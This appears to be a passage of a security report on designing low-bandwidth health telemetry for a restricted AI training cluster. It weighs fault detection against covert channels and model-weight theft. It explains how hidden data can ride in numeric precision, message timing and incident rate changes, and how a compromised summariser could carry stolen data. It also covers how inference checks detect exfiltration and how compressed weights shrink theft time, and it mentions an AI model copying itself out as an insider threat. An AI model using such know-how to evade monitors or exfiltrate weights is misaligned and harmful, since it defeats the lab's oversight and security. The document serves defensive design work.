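| Gold | About 10 MB | 116 bytes/s |

The daily data rate for Bronze is ambiguous. Shin, Osborne and colleagues call Bronze datasets "terabyte-scale", which fits 1 TB a day. But they also show raw data as a separate stage before Bronze, which would put Bronze at 10 GB a day. Either way, the finished products are about 100,000 times smaller than the largest stream.

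At 116 bytes per second, the Gold data would fit within the illustrative cluster's limit of 159. This shows that a large computing centre's finished products can be very small, but not that they are enough to find faults. Gold data includes products for many purposes, and Oak Ridge's engineers can always go back to the earlier stages when they have questions about a chart, while an engineer outside the boundary would have only the Gold data.

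### A message for the illustrative cluster

These methods can be combined into a message that leaves the cluster once a minute. It has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Bytes per minute | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of every node | 12,500 nodes × 2 bits | 3,125 | 52 bytes/s |
| Rack statistics | 1,563 racks × 10 signals × 4 bytes | 62,520 | 1,042 bytes/s |
| Event records | About 1.7 events × 64 bytes | 110 | 2 bytes/s |
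| Total | | About 65,800 | 1.1 kB/s |

Two bits per node can represent four states: healthy, suspect, out of service and no data. The nodes always appear in the same order, so the message can omit their names. A node with fewer than eight GPUs reporting can't count as healthy, so a missing GPU doesn't go unnoticed.

The rack statistics are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of ten signals. Reasonable signals would be GPU temperature, clock speed, power draw, utilisation, remapped rows, NVLink errors, network traffic, network errors, coolant temperature and the number of GPUs reporting. One byte can hold 256 values, enough to record temperature in steps of half a degree, clock speed in steps of 0.01 GHz and power in steps of 5 W.

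Each 64-byte event record covers one fault. Sixteen bytes hold the time, the node and GPU, the fault code, the recommended action and the number of repeats. Another 40 hold four values for each of the ten signals: the GPU's latest reading, its average over the past hour, and the median and highest readings among its peers. The last eight are for error checking and future use. The record is a tenth the size of NVSentinel's sample.

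The estimate of 1.7 events a minute comes from Summit, which had 251,859 GPU errors in 2020 on 27,756 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 2,500 errors a day. At the error rates of Delta's GPUs, they would have about 2,050 a day if they were H100s and 3,700 if they were A100s. The event records would therefore take between 1.5 and 3 bytes per second. Most of the errors don't need a repair. Shin, Oles and colleagues link the vast majority of Summit's to users' programs.

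The average is reliable only if software inside the cluster merges repeated errors. A single node produced 8,462 of Summit's 8,736 NVLink errors. At 64 bytes an entry, the duplicates from Delta's unattended memory error would have used 44 bytes per second, more than 20 times the allowance for the whole cluster. If the record included a repeat count, an occasional update would be enough.

The complete message adds up to about 35 GB a year. That is less than the 50 GB that RAND's SL4 example allows for a 1 TB model, but seven times the 5 GB that remains after the safety margin. An attacker who replaced the whole stream with stolen data would need almost three years to send the model's effective 100 GB.

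The rack statistics make up 95% of the message, so they are the obvious part to cut. Sending them every ten minutes would reduce the total to about 158 bytes per second, which is just under the limit but leaves no room for encryption, message headers or other traffic. Leaving them out would reduce it to 54 bytes per second. If the operator also sent the full list of node states only once an hour, with just the changes in between, the total would fall to about 3 bytes per second.

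At that size, an engineer outside would depend entirely on the fault detectors inside. The rack statistics partly check those detectors, because they are calculated from the readings without a program judging what is abnormal. If the detectors stop working, the summary might still list every node as healthy while the temperatures rise.

### An overheating rack

The message works well for a fault that affects a whole rack. Kadel and colleagues simulated cooling faults by raising the temperature of the air entering a node by 4–6 °C for one to two hours. A similar rise in a rack's coolant temperature would change the mean by 8 to 12 steps in the next message. If the GPUs then got hot enough to throttle, the minimum clock speed would also fall.

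A heavy workload can also raise temperatures, but it raises power draw too. Kadel and colleagues look for heat that the power draw doesn't explain, and an engineer outside could do the same, since the message includes both measurements. The engineer could also compare the rack with others running the same job. Ten-minute statistics would delay the warning by up to nine minutes, which is tolerable for a fault that lasts an hour if software on site makes the urgent adjustments.

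### A grey node

A single slow node is much harder to see in the rack statistics. If one GPU throttles from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz, the rack's mean clock speed falls by less than 0.01 GHz, or less than one step. The minimum would show the drop but not which of the 64 GPUs was responsible. A weak power supply could go unnoticed, because if one node's GPUs draw 10–15% less than normal, the rack's mean power falls by only 1–2%, and ordinary variation between racks could easily hide that.

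An engineer outside would therefore rely on a detector inside, such as Guard, to change the node's state to "suspect". The event record would show the node's readings next to those of its peers, so the engineer could judge whether the flag was reasonable. Most flags could still be false alarms, but at Guard's error rates a daily record for each of about 1,650 flagged nodes would add only 1.2 bytes per second.

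Anyone who receives the node states could also count how often each node is sent for repair. Liu and colleagues found that a node sent for repair three times in a week was almost certainly beyond fixing, and their staff marked such nodes for replacement without further tests.

The design can't reveal the grey nodes that the detector misses. Amazon's main signal for a slow job is the time each training step takes. The message leaves out step time because that would describe the training run as well as the hardware, so someone inside has to watch it.

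### A fault nobody foresaw

The strongest argument for sending raw data is that a summary contains only what its designers thought to include. In Lablup's slow 60-node job, for example, every node looked healthy by itself. A summary might have shown low GPU utilisation on about eight racks while the data loaded, but it would have contained nothing to suggest that the pattern of storage reads was the cause.

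The raw data can stay available inside the cluster, however. Storing the 54 GPU fields every second for a week would take about 6.5 TB, and storing all of Lablup's metrics every 30 seconds for a year would take about 21 TB. Oak Ridge keeps its largest stream in a message queue for three days, in a searchable database for a week, in bulk storage for five years, and on tape permanently. A lab could do the same inside the boundary, keeping its most detailed data in searchable storage only briefly.

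When the summary shows something odd, an engineer outside can ask on-site staff to search the stored data. Once they understand the fault, they can write a rule to detect it and test the rule on old data. Kadel and colleagues processed 79 days of telemetry from their 118 nodes in about 43 minutes, including training the models. At the same rate per node, the illustrative cluster would need about 51 hours on the same hardware, or less if several machines shared the work. The new fault would then get its own code in the event record, and the message would stay the same size.

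This approach still depends on somebody noticing the problem. If all ten signals stay normal and no detector raises an alert, nothing in the message will prompt a search. Lablup's engineers knew something was wrong because the data took hours to load. On a restricted cluster, staff on site would have to notice a delay like that.

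## What could health telemetry reveal or be made to carry?

Even a small health summary sent outside the lab may reveal things the lab would rather keep private, such as when a training run begins. An attacker who has taken over machines inside the boundary may also use the stream to send out other data, such as a password. Leaving sensitive facts out of the summary reduces the first risk but does little about the second, because the attacker chooses what to send.

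### What honest readings reveal

The node states in the illustrative cluster's one-minute message show how many nodes the lab has and how often they fail. The power and utilisation figures show which racks are busy, so a large job is visible when thousands of GPUs start or stop together. A reader who saw all 100,000 GPUs busy for 60 days could calculate that the run used about 144 million GPU-hours, which is a reasonable indication of the scale of the lab's next model.

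By default, Fleet Intelligence also collects driver and firmware versions, which an attacker could match against published security flaws, and public IP addresses, which give a rough location. Encryption hides this data from eavesdroppers, but not from the vendor or anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems.

Readings can also show what kind of work a GPU is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) examined whether a regulator could spot undeclared training from ordinary health data. They recorded nine values once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Their data covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine GPU models.

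A classifier given only these values was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a GPU was training during a 30-second window, and almost as accurate with five-second windows. It was at least 99.4% accurate on a GPU model missing from its training data. Deliberate disguises lowered accuracy to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, but a lab sending honest telemetry to its vendor wouldn't use them.

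The method never touches the weights, the training data or the settings of the run, which is why Rahman and Tajdari call it privacy-preserving. But a rival with the same nine readings could still learn when the lab was training and when it was serving customers.

Power draw alone may reveal what kind of work a GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The most recognisable feature of training was the weight update at the end of each step. In a smaller comparison on an AMD GPU, *Minos* (2026) describes power spikes throughout a language model's inference, while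 a scientific program stayed near idle except for occasional large bursts.

These studies identify broad classes of work, but none shows that health readings reveal which model is running or how the lab trains it. The probe also sampled ten million times a second, far faster than any health monitor, though Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one sample in 256 barely affected the result.

The sampling rate matters more at the level of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's total power draw. GPUs in training draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. A detector that looked for this cycle identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average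 over no more than half a second. These results come from synthetic data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector.

A one-minute average would blur dozens of these cycles together. The illustrative message leaves out the time each training step takes, but frequent power readings would reveal it. For example, Amazon's 8.4-second steps should be visible in readings taken every second. Summarizing over longer intervals therefore protects the lab's privacy as well as saving bandwidth, although the standard deviation of power may still reveal something about the cycle.

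The same applies to a landlord's power meter, which sits outside the boundary. A lab that rents its building could agree that the landlord keeps only one-minute averages.

### Lampson's confinement problem

An attacker inside the boundary could also use telemetry to send out data unrelated to the machines' health. Lampson (1973) described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. If the program does leak the data, the customer will usually see no sign of it.

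Lampson sorted the routes into three groups. Storage channels are files or other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are messages that the program has to send, such as the bill for its services. Covert channels were never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs for everyone else.

Of the leakage channels Lampson describes, telemetry most resembles the bill for a service. The lab can't simply block telemetry because the outside recipient needs it, and the sender could encode extra information in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

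The complete remedy, which Lampson called masking, is to let the customer decide everything the program puts into the channel. This works for a bill because the customer can calculate it from a published price list, but not for a temperature, which the lab has to rely on the machine to report. Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity.

### Where hidden data could sit

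Free text has the most room for hidden data, because a raw log line can contain almost anything and the receiving software usually accepts it. Numbers can carry hidden data too, because computers often store them with more precision than anyone needs. An uncompressed temperature takes up eight bytes, though the value fits in one, so the other seven could carry other data without making the reading less useful.

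The timing and choice of messages can also carry information, even if every message is accurate. A sender can vary whether and when to send an alert and which of several faults to report first, and a receiver can observe these differences. Sending messages on a strict schedule removes most of the information in the timing, but the sender can still choose the content.

To get data out through health telemetry, an attacker must control something inside the cluster that can influence the stream and have a way to read the stream outside. The thing inside could be malicious code in an update, a dishonest employee, or a faulty component from a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it. Reading the stream is easier if it goes to a vendor's cloud than if it stays within the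 lab's own isolated network, where the attacker would need a second foothold.

### How much leakage is acceptable?

The US government tried to put numbers on acceptable leakage for computers that hold classified information. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains the thresholds in the Defense Department's security criteria:

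| Capacity of a covert channel | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Remove it if possible, otherwise keep records of its use |
| Above 1 bit per second | Remove it or reduce it to 1 bit per second if possible, and keep records of its use |
| Above 100 bits per second | Not appropriate in a secure computer |

The guide concedes that no specific policy justified the two lower thresholds. The highest was roughly the speed of an old computer terminal. The illustrative cluster's limit of 159 bytes per second, or 1,272 bits per second, is more than 12 times that. The comparison is harsh, because the thresholds apply to unintended channels and 1,272 bits per second is the limit for the whole telemetry stream. But an attacker who took over the stream completely could send at most that much.

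The National Computer Security Center preferred to set limits on covert channels according to what the attacker might steal. In one of the two examples in its guide, a computer processes up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. One image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so 18 images would leak in an hour, under 0.2% of the total. The guide treats that risk as negligible, partly because such a long leak would probably show up in the records.

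In the second case, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key expires before all of it can leak.

A cluster holds model weights, which resemble the satellite images, and passwords and keys, which resemble the second example. At 100 bits per second, leaking the illustrative model's effective 100 GB would take about 250 years.

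Current US guidance lets each organisation set its own limits on covert-channel capacity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalogue of security controls on which Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft. Under one of these controls, reproduced in csf.tools' *SC-31*, an organisation must identify possible covert channels and estimate the capacity of each. It can also test which channels an attacker could use, reduce their capacity to a chosen limit, and measure that capacity in normal operation, but these steps are optional. The control is not part of NIST's standard sets for low, moderate or high security, so a lab that adopted the high set unchanged would not have to do this analysis.

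Limiting covert channels is more realistic than banning them because removing every one usually greatly reduces performance, according to NIST's notes in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*. myctrl.tools' *SC-31(3) Measure Bandwidth In Operational Environments* adds that a channel's capacity in real use may differ significantly from its capacity in a laboratory.

### Why checking the contents works badly for sensors

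A lab could inspect each message for hidden data before it leaves. This works best when the inspector can calculate what the message should contain, which is nearly possible for text that AI models produce.

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, using a number called the seed to determine the random choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a method in which a separate trusted server repeats the calculation with the same prompt and seed, then compares the results. An attacker who changes tokens to carry hidden data creates mismatches. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited the data an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

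Even this check leaves a gap, because GPUs don't always produce the same result twice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often results differed when nobody was attacking. Depending on the model, between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed, and between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch.

A patient attacker can hide among those differences, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up the evidence over many responses. Their detector caught attackers who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Even after 250 responses, it missed some who knew the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. The researchers conclude that holding attackers to such low rates could meaningfully slow the theft of weights but would not protect small secrets.

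An inspector has much less to check a sensor reading against. Nobody can calculate exactly what a GPU's temperature should be, since even GPUs drawing almost the same power differed widely in temperature on Summit. Software could learn what is normal for each GPU and flag a reading that is 20 degrees too high, but it couldn't tell whether the last digit should be a 3 or a 4.

Statistical tests on those last digits would not help much either, because sensor noise and encrypted data both look random. Similarly, the National Computer Security Center concluded that investigators can use records of covert channel use to measure how much someone has sent, but generally can't recover the contents, because the sender may have encrypted them. The only patterns they can safely dismiss as noise are constant strings of zeros or ones.

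Some telemetry is easier to check. The lab can compare serial numbers with purchase records and software versions with its approved list, and a technician can confirm that a node is out of service. Physical checks like those in Kadel and colleagues' fault detector also make large falsifications harder. None of these checks covers the small variations in temperature, power and clock speed that make up most of the readings.

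### What narrows the channel

Since inspection can't find everything, the lab has to leave less room for hidden data. Fixed formats are the easiest way to do this. The illustrative message already has no free text, but its event records leave more room. Each has 40 bytes of readings and some spare space, which should be filled with zeros until the lab needs it. Without the readings, an engineer would have to rely on the fault code alone.

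Rounding each remaining rack statistic to one of four bands would shrink it from eight bits to two, cutting that part of the message, and its room for hidden data, by three quarters. The lost precision might matter little for GPU temperature, since an engineer mainly needs to know whether a GPU is hot enough to throttle. Coolant temperature needs finer steps, because the early rise from a cooling fault might be too small to change the band.

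Averaging readings across a rack also helps because the mean hides most of the detail in any one GPU's reading, though this makes faults harder to find. The minimum and maximum still each pass on a single GPU's reading unchanged. A lab that worried more about hidden data than about hot spots could drop them, or round them more coarsely than the mean.

Independent sensors can catch a machine that reports false values. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under an attacker's control can invent GPU readings or replay old ones, while a probe on the power cable measures the current directly. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug during 49 workloads. In a cluster, the BMC provides separate readings from inside the same server, but an attacker might take over both the BMC and the server's software. A meter on the rack's power feed is safer because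 the server's software can't change its readings. However, it measures only the rack's total power, so it would expose a large false reading but not a small one.

Any such comparison needs a record of normal behaviour, and an attacker present when the lab makes that record can corrupt it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and trained a detector only on permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training. When the training recordings left out a kind of permitted work, the detector usually raised constant alarms, which made the omission obvious.

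Contamination of the reference recordings was harder to notice. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one hidden run completely, and the detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still caught more than 99% of that training. A lab should therefore make its reference recordings when the machines are new and it has just checked their software, and prevent later data from changing the threshold automatically.

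The power meter readings that reveal when a server is misreporting also show when the lab is training. They should go to the software that prepares the summary, not directly to an outside dashboard.

The software that summarises the readings should run on a separate machine from the nodes it reports on. In Lampson's terms, the nodes are confined programs and the summariser is a trusted one. The summariser accepts raw readings, rounds and averages them, and writes the only message that leaves. An attacker on the nodes can then influence the message only through the readings, and can't add a field or send an extra record. The summariser can be small enough for reviewers to read in full, which is much easier than vetting everything on 12,500 nodes.

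| Measure | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formats | Free text, unused fields | The values themselves |
| Coarse rounding | Spare precision | The choice of band |
| Averaging | Most of each GPU's individual detail | Minimum and maximum values, or many nodes acting together |
| Independent sensors | Large false readings | Small false readings |
| Separate summariser | Direct control of the message | Influence through the readings |

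With all five in place, an attacker on the nodes would have to make many machines misreport in noticeable ways to send much data. For example, node states could in principle carry 52 bytes per second, but real nodes rarely change state, so an engineer would immediately notice thousands of them repeatedly switching between healthy and suspect.

### If the summariser is compromised

All these protections depend on the summariser. An attacker who controls it can ignore the real readings and fill every field with stolen data. As long as each value fits the format, a device that checks the format at the boundary will find nothing wrong. A careful attacker would imitate plausible temperatures, which would reduce the amount of data they could hide but not eliminate it. The lab can't reliably calculate that reduction, so it should assume that the attacker can use every byte of the stream.

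The only remaining protection is then the size of the stream, provided that hardware outside the summariser's control enforces it. This is Lampson's cheaper alternative, and it is why the SL5 draft puts its cap in hardware. The limit is effective for weights but almost useless for anything small:

| Stolen data | At 159 bytes per second | At 3 bytes per second | At 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
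| 16-character password (16 bytes) | 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds | 21 minutes |
| 256-bit encryption key (32 bytes) | 0.2 seconds | 11 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 1,000-word description of a training method (6 kB) | 38 seconds | 33 minutes | 6 days |
| Model weights, effective size (100 GB) | 20 years | 1,000 years | 250,000 years |

The middle column shows the rate of the smallest summary for the illustrative cluster, which omits rack statistics. The last column shows the rate that the 1993 guide recommended ignoring. Even at that rate, an attacker could send out a description of a training method within a week.

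That description could be very valuable. According to RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The main defence RAND proposes is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people and machines hold each secret. For a cluster, that means keeping design documents and research notes off the nodes and away from the summariser. But the training code has to be on the nodes, so anyone who controls them can still learn much of the method.

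A leaked key can expose far more data than the key itself contains. A thief who had stolen or copied one of the encrypted disks that carry large transfers between SL5 enclaves would need only the 32-byte key to read the weights, and the telemetry stream could deliver it in a fraction of a second. Limiting the stream further would not solve this, because any useful health feed is fast enough to leak a key. The draft calls for AI chips with secure key storage in hardware, and malicious software on the server can't read a key that never leaves that storage. The lab can also make sure that passwords used inside the boundary don't work anywhere else, and change its disk keys after each transfer.

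## Can the outbound stream be held to a fixed rate?

A cap on bytes limits how much data can leave the cluster, but changes in traffic below the cap still reveal information. If the cluster sends more when machines fail, anyone watching the traffic can tell that machines are failing, even if they can't read the messages. A fixed-rate stream avoids this by sending messages of constant size at constant intervals, whether or not there is anything to report.

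*RFC 9347* (Hopps), an internet standard, describes how to hide the size and frequency of network traffic by packing it into encrypted packets of one size and sending them at a steady rate. The standard is for general network links, but a health summary is an easy case because the operator knows its size in advance.

### How the stream works

The operator chooses a total rate and the size of a frame, which is one message on the line. Dividing the rate by the frame size gives the number of frames per second. For the illustrative cluster, 2 kB per second could be two frames a second with 1,000 bytes of content each. The one-minute summary would use 1.1 kB per second, leaving about 900 bytes per second free. The calculations below leave out headers, which would add a few dozen bytes to each frame.

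This rate is more than 12 times the cluster's limit of 159 bytes per second, and it would meet RAND's SL4 rule only if the model took up about 12.6 TB.

A frame leaves the cluster in five steps:

1. The summariser puts its summaries and event records in a queue.
2. A separate device, the pacer, has its own clock. At each tick it takes the next 1,000 bytes from the queue, splitting long messages across frames and combining short ones.
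3. If the queue holds less than 1,000 bytes, the pacer fills the rest of the frame with padding. If the summariser is late, the whole frame is padding and the message waits for the next one.
4. The pacer encrypts the frame, adds a sequence number and sends it. Once encrypted, padding looks the same as data.
5. A hardware limit between the pacer and the outside world blocks anything faster than the agreed rate.

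Hopps's main improvement on an older way of padding traffic is to split and combine messages. The older method could put only one packet in each frame, so a 64-byte event record would have used up a whole 1,000-byte frame. With combining, 15 records fit in one frame.

The pacer has to be separate from the summariser, because an attacker who has taken over the summariser could otherwise signal by sending some frames a few milliseconds late. If the summariser also did the encryption, the attacker could leave stolen data readable to anyone tapping the line. The parts of a frame that encryption doesn't cover also need to stay constant. Hopps warns that two unprotected bits in the packet header, which routers use to report congestion, could form a covert channel, so the standard recommends leaving that feature off by default.

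The hardware limit can be as simple as a serial cable whose clock runs only at 19,200 bits per second, a common speed for older instruments. Such a cable carries about 1.9 kB per second regardless of the software at either end. A one-way gateway doesn't limit the rate, because it controls only the direction of the data. Owl Cyber Defense, which makes such gateways, has announced one that will run at up to 100 gigabits per second, at which the 1 TB model could leave in 80 seconds.

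The lab should also check that the limit works. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for their outbound cap calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out. For a fixed-rate line, staff could take over the summariser, send the pacer a large file and measure how much arrives outside.

### Why the rate has to stay the same during an incident

If messages are all the same size and sent at fixed intervals, an observer without the key learns only that the line is working. The recipient, who has the key, can still find data hidden in the contents, but never more than the cap allows.

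A stream that speeds up during incidents gives engineers more data when they most want it, but the changes in speed can leak information. Suppose the stream has a normal speed and an incident speed, and can switch once a minute. Malicious software inside the cluster could trigger false alarms to encode a message, with fast minutes for ones and slow minutes for zeros. Anyone who could see the line could read the message without breaking the stream's encryption. At one bit a minute, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four hours. That rate is below the 0.1 bits per second that the 1993 US guide on covert channels recommended ignoring, but it is fast enough to steal a key that stays in use all day.

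The higher speed also raises the real cap. If the line ran at 180 kB per second during incidents, a thief could send out the model's effective 100 GB in 6.4 days of incidents, and could create as many incidents as needed. A lab should therefore use the fastest speed the hardware allows when it calculates how long a theft would take.

Hopps allows a variable rate on shared networks, where a constant stream could crowd out other traffic during congestion. Observers can see the rate change, but this is harmless as long as the hidden traffic doesn't affect the congestion. If it might, Hopps recommends a constant rate, but allows one only when the operator controls the whole path. A dedicated line out of the cluster meets this condition.

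Changing the rate on a timetable set in advance, such as a faster hour at each change of shift, would reveal nothing about the cluster, because the timetable doesn't depend on what the machines are doing. The extra bytes would still add to the total a thief could take.

### Sending without acknowledgements

On an ordinary connection, the receiver acknowledges each packet and the sender resends any that go missing. A one-way gateway blocks the acknowledgements. Hopps's standard suits such a gateway because it uses no acknowledgements for individual packets, and because staff can set the keys by hand at each end, so the two machines don't have to negotiate them.

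The receiver detects missing frames by their sequence numbers, which must go up by one with each frame. A jump from 5,012 to 5,014 means frame 5,013 is missing. The receiver can't request a resend, so the sender has to include enough extra data to make up for lost frames.

The easiest way to protect important records from lost frames is to send them twice. If the line lost one frame in a thousand, the illustrative cluster would lose two or three of its 2,500 event records a day. If every record went out twice and losses were independent, both copies of a record would be lost about once every 400 days. The copies should be at least a minute apart, because a loose cable can destroy many frames in a row. Rack statistics don't need repeating, since a fresh set arrives a minute later.

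Error-correcting codes add less data than repeating every frame. For every ten frames, the pacer can send an eleventh that records, for each bit position, whether the number of ones in the ten frames was odd or even. If one of the ten is lost, the receiver can work out its bits from the other nine and the eleventh. This adds 10% more data, compared with 100% for a full repeat, but the receiver may wait about five seconds to rebuild a frame, and it can't rebuild two frames lost from the same group. Stronger codes can recover several lost frames but add more data.

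A fixed-rate stream can repeat past events in space it would otherwise fill with padding. The spare 900 bytes per second could carry every event from the past eight hours once a minute, so a receiver that had been offline overnight would catch up within about a minute. Repeats are also safer than arbitrary padding, which could hide data because receivers normally discard it, while software can check a repeat against the original, byte for byte. Any remaining padding should be all zeros before encryption, so that a checker can spot anything else.

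A fixed rate also makes an interruption easy to detect. At two frames a second, a ten-second gap means 20 frames are missing, which is a clear reason to phone the site. But arriving frames prove only that the pacer works, because it would keep sending padding after the summariser had crashed. Each summary therefore needs its own counter and timestamp, and the outside software should raise an alarm if these stop advancing.

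Problems take longer to detect on a slower stream. Hopps suggests that receivers allow for out-of-order frames by waiting for about three later ones, unless a timer runs out first. At two frames per second, that takes 1.5 seconds. A stream at 159 bytes per second might send one 1,272-byte frame every eight seconds, making the wait 24 seconds. Smaller, more frequent frames would shorten the wait, but headers of about 60 bytes would take up over a third of a 159-byte frame.

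### How long a theft would take

The time needed to steal the weights depends on their size and the rate of the stream:

time = size ÷ rate

Sending out the illustrative 1 TB model would take 26 hours at 10.8 MB per second, the rate from reading the 54 GPU fields every second. It would take 64 days at 180 kB per second, the rate from reading the same fields every minute, and about 16 years at 2 kB per second.

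A thief would first compress the weights. The ordinary method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model still runs efficiently. *Float8@2bits* (2026) notes that quantizing to eight bits does almost no damage, while going below four is difficult. Its method reaches about two bits per weight without the training data.

A thief can use a compressed copy that runs poorly, as long as it can be repaired. Brown and colleagues took Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and replaced each group of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then recorded the remaining error in the same way. This cut the model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. They then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to create it. The repaired model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5 for the original. Random weights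 that went through the same repair scored 25.6, about as well as guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, dropping from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, though Brown and colleagues repaired the model with only 50 million tokens. They also found signs that larger models compress better. Llama-3-70B's weights stayed numerically close to the originals at 0.1 bits per weight, but the team lacked the resources to test how well the compressed model answered questions.

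The illustrative model already uses eight bits per weight, so going to 1.15 bits shrinks it about sevenfold, to 144 GB. RAND's advice to count a tenth of the real size is stricter, at 0.8 bits per weight. The table shows how long each version would take to steal if the thief had the whole stream:

| Version of the 1 TB model | Size | At 10.8 MB/s | At 180 kB/s | At 2 kB/s | At 159 bytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
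| As stored, 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 26 hours | 64 days | 16 years | 200 years |
| 2 bits, ordinary quantization | 250 GB | 6 hours | 16 days | 4 years | 50 years |
| 1.15 bits, tested on a small model | 144 GB | 4 hours | 9 days | 2.3 years | 29 years |
| 0.8 bits, RAND's safety margin | 100 GB | 2.6 hours | 6 days | 19 months | 20 years |
| 0.1 bits, not tested for quality | 12.5 GB | 19 minutes | 19 hours | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |

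Sending a copy of the GPU fields every minute would be unsafe under any of these assumptions. The 2 kB stream is safe under the compression that researchers have tested, but not under the most extreme case. If that case is realistic for trillion-parameter models, only something close to the 159-byte limit would make stealing the weights take more than a year. Brown and colleagues also trained a model to resist compression, but this increased the compressed size of the weights by only 3–10%, which would add at most two months to a 19-month theft.

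A long theft gives the lab more time to notice. Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. They assume that p is 0.1%, which gives a thief taking 100 GB at 2 kB per second a 56% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 99% at 180 kB per second. If p were 1%, the 2 kB theft would succeed only 0.3% of the time. Slowing the stream is therefore much more useful alongside decent monitoring. The formula doesn't account for the traces a thief would leave on the cluster by compressing the weights there before sending them.

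The lab can also change the weights while the theft is under way. The weights change constantly during training, so a thief who copied them slowly would end up with pieces of many different versions. For a finished model, Brown and colleagues tried regularly rearranging the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces taken on different days wouldn't fit together. They found that an attacker could undo much of this with some algebra and a little training. Recovering one layer took little compute, but recovering the whole model at once looked much harder, so the method may slow a thief but not stop one.

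### A failure storm

A fixed-rate stream is under most strain when everything breaks together. Suppose a fault in the power supply or the network hits all 12,500 nodes, and each sends one 64-byte event record, 800 kB in total. The regular summary leaves about 900 bytes per second free, so the records would take about 15 minutes to leave. Priority rules can shorten this:

| Rule during the storm | Room for events | Time to send 800 kB |
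|---|---|---|
| Events use only the spare capacity | 903 bytes/s | 15 minutes |
| Rack statistics go out every ten minutes | 1,842 bytes/s | 7.2 minutes |
| Rack statistics stop | 1,946 bytes/s | 6.9 minutes |

Slowing the rack statistics works almost as well as stopping them, and it is better because it preserves temperature readings, one of the few ways to tell a cooling failure from a software crash. Neither rule affects the stream's timing, because the frames stay the same size and only their contents change. At 159 bytes per second, the same storm would take about two hours to report, even with no rack statistics.

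The list of node states should go first, so an engineer outside can see the scale of the problem before the last record arrives. The list is only 3,125 bytes, which takes less than two seconds to send at 2 kB per second. New faults should follow in time order, because the earliest is the most likely cause of the others. Repeats of old events can wait until the queue is empty.

The summariser can shrink the storm further by merging records. If all eight nodes in a rack report the same fault, it can send one record with a count, cutting the total to 100 kB and the sending time to under two minutes. Without any merging, if each of the 100,000 GPUs reported separately, the records would total 6.4 MB and take about two hours to send in the spare capacity.

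The summariser should also allow each node only one waiting record until every other node has had a turn. Otherwise one faulty or hostile machine could fill the queue and delay a genuine alarm.

### One budget for every outbound flow

Health data is rarely the only thing leaving a cluster, and a thief can use any of the flows. If a lab sent separate 2 kB-per-second streams to the chip maker, the cloud provider, the on-call staff and the landlord, the total would be 8 kB per second, and the effective 100 GB could leave in under five months instead of 19. Sending one stream and copying it outside the boundary serves the same four recipients with a quarter of the outbound data. However, every recipient then gets only what the least trusted one may see, unless software outside the boundary removes some fields first.

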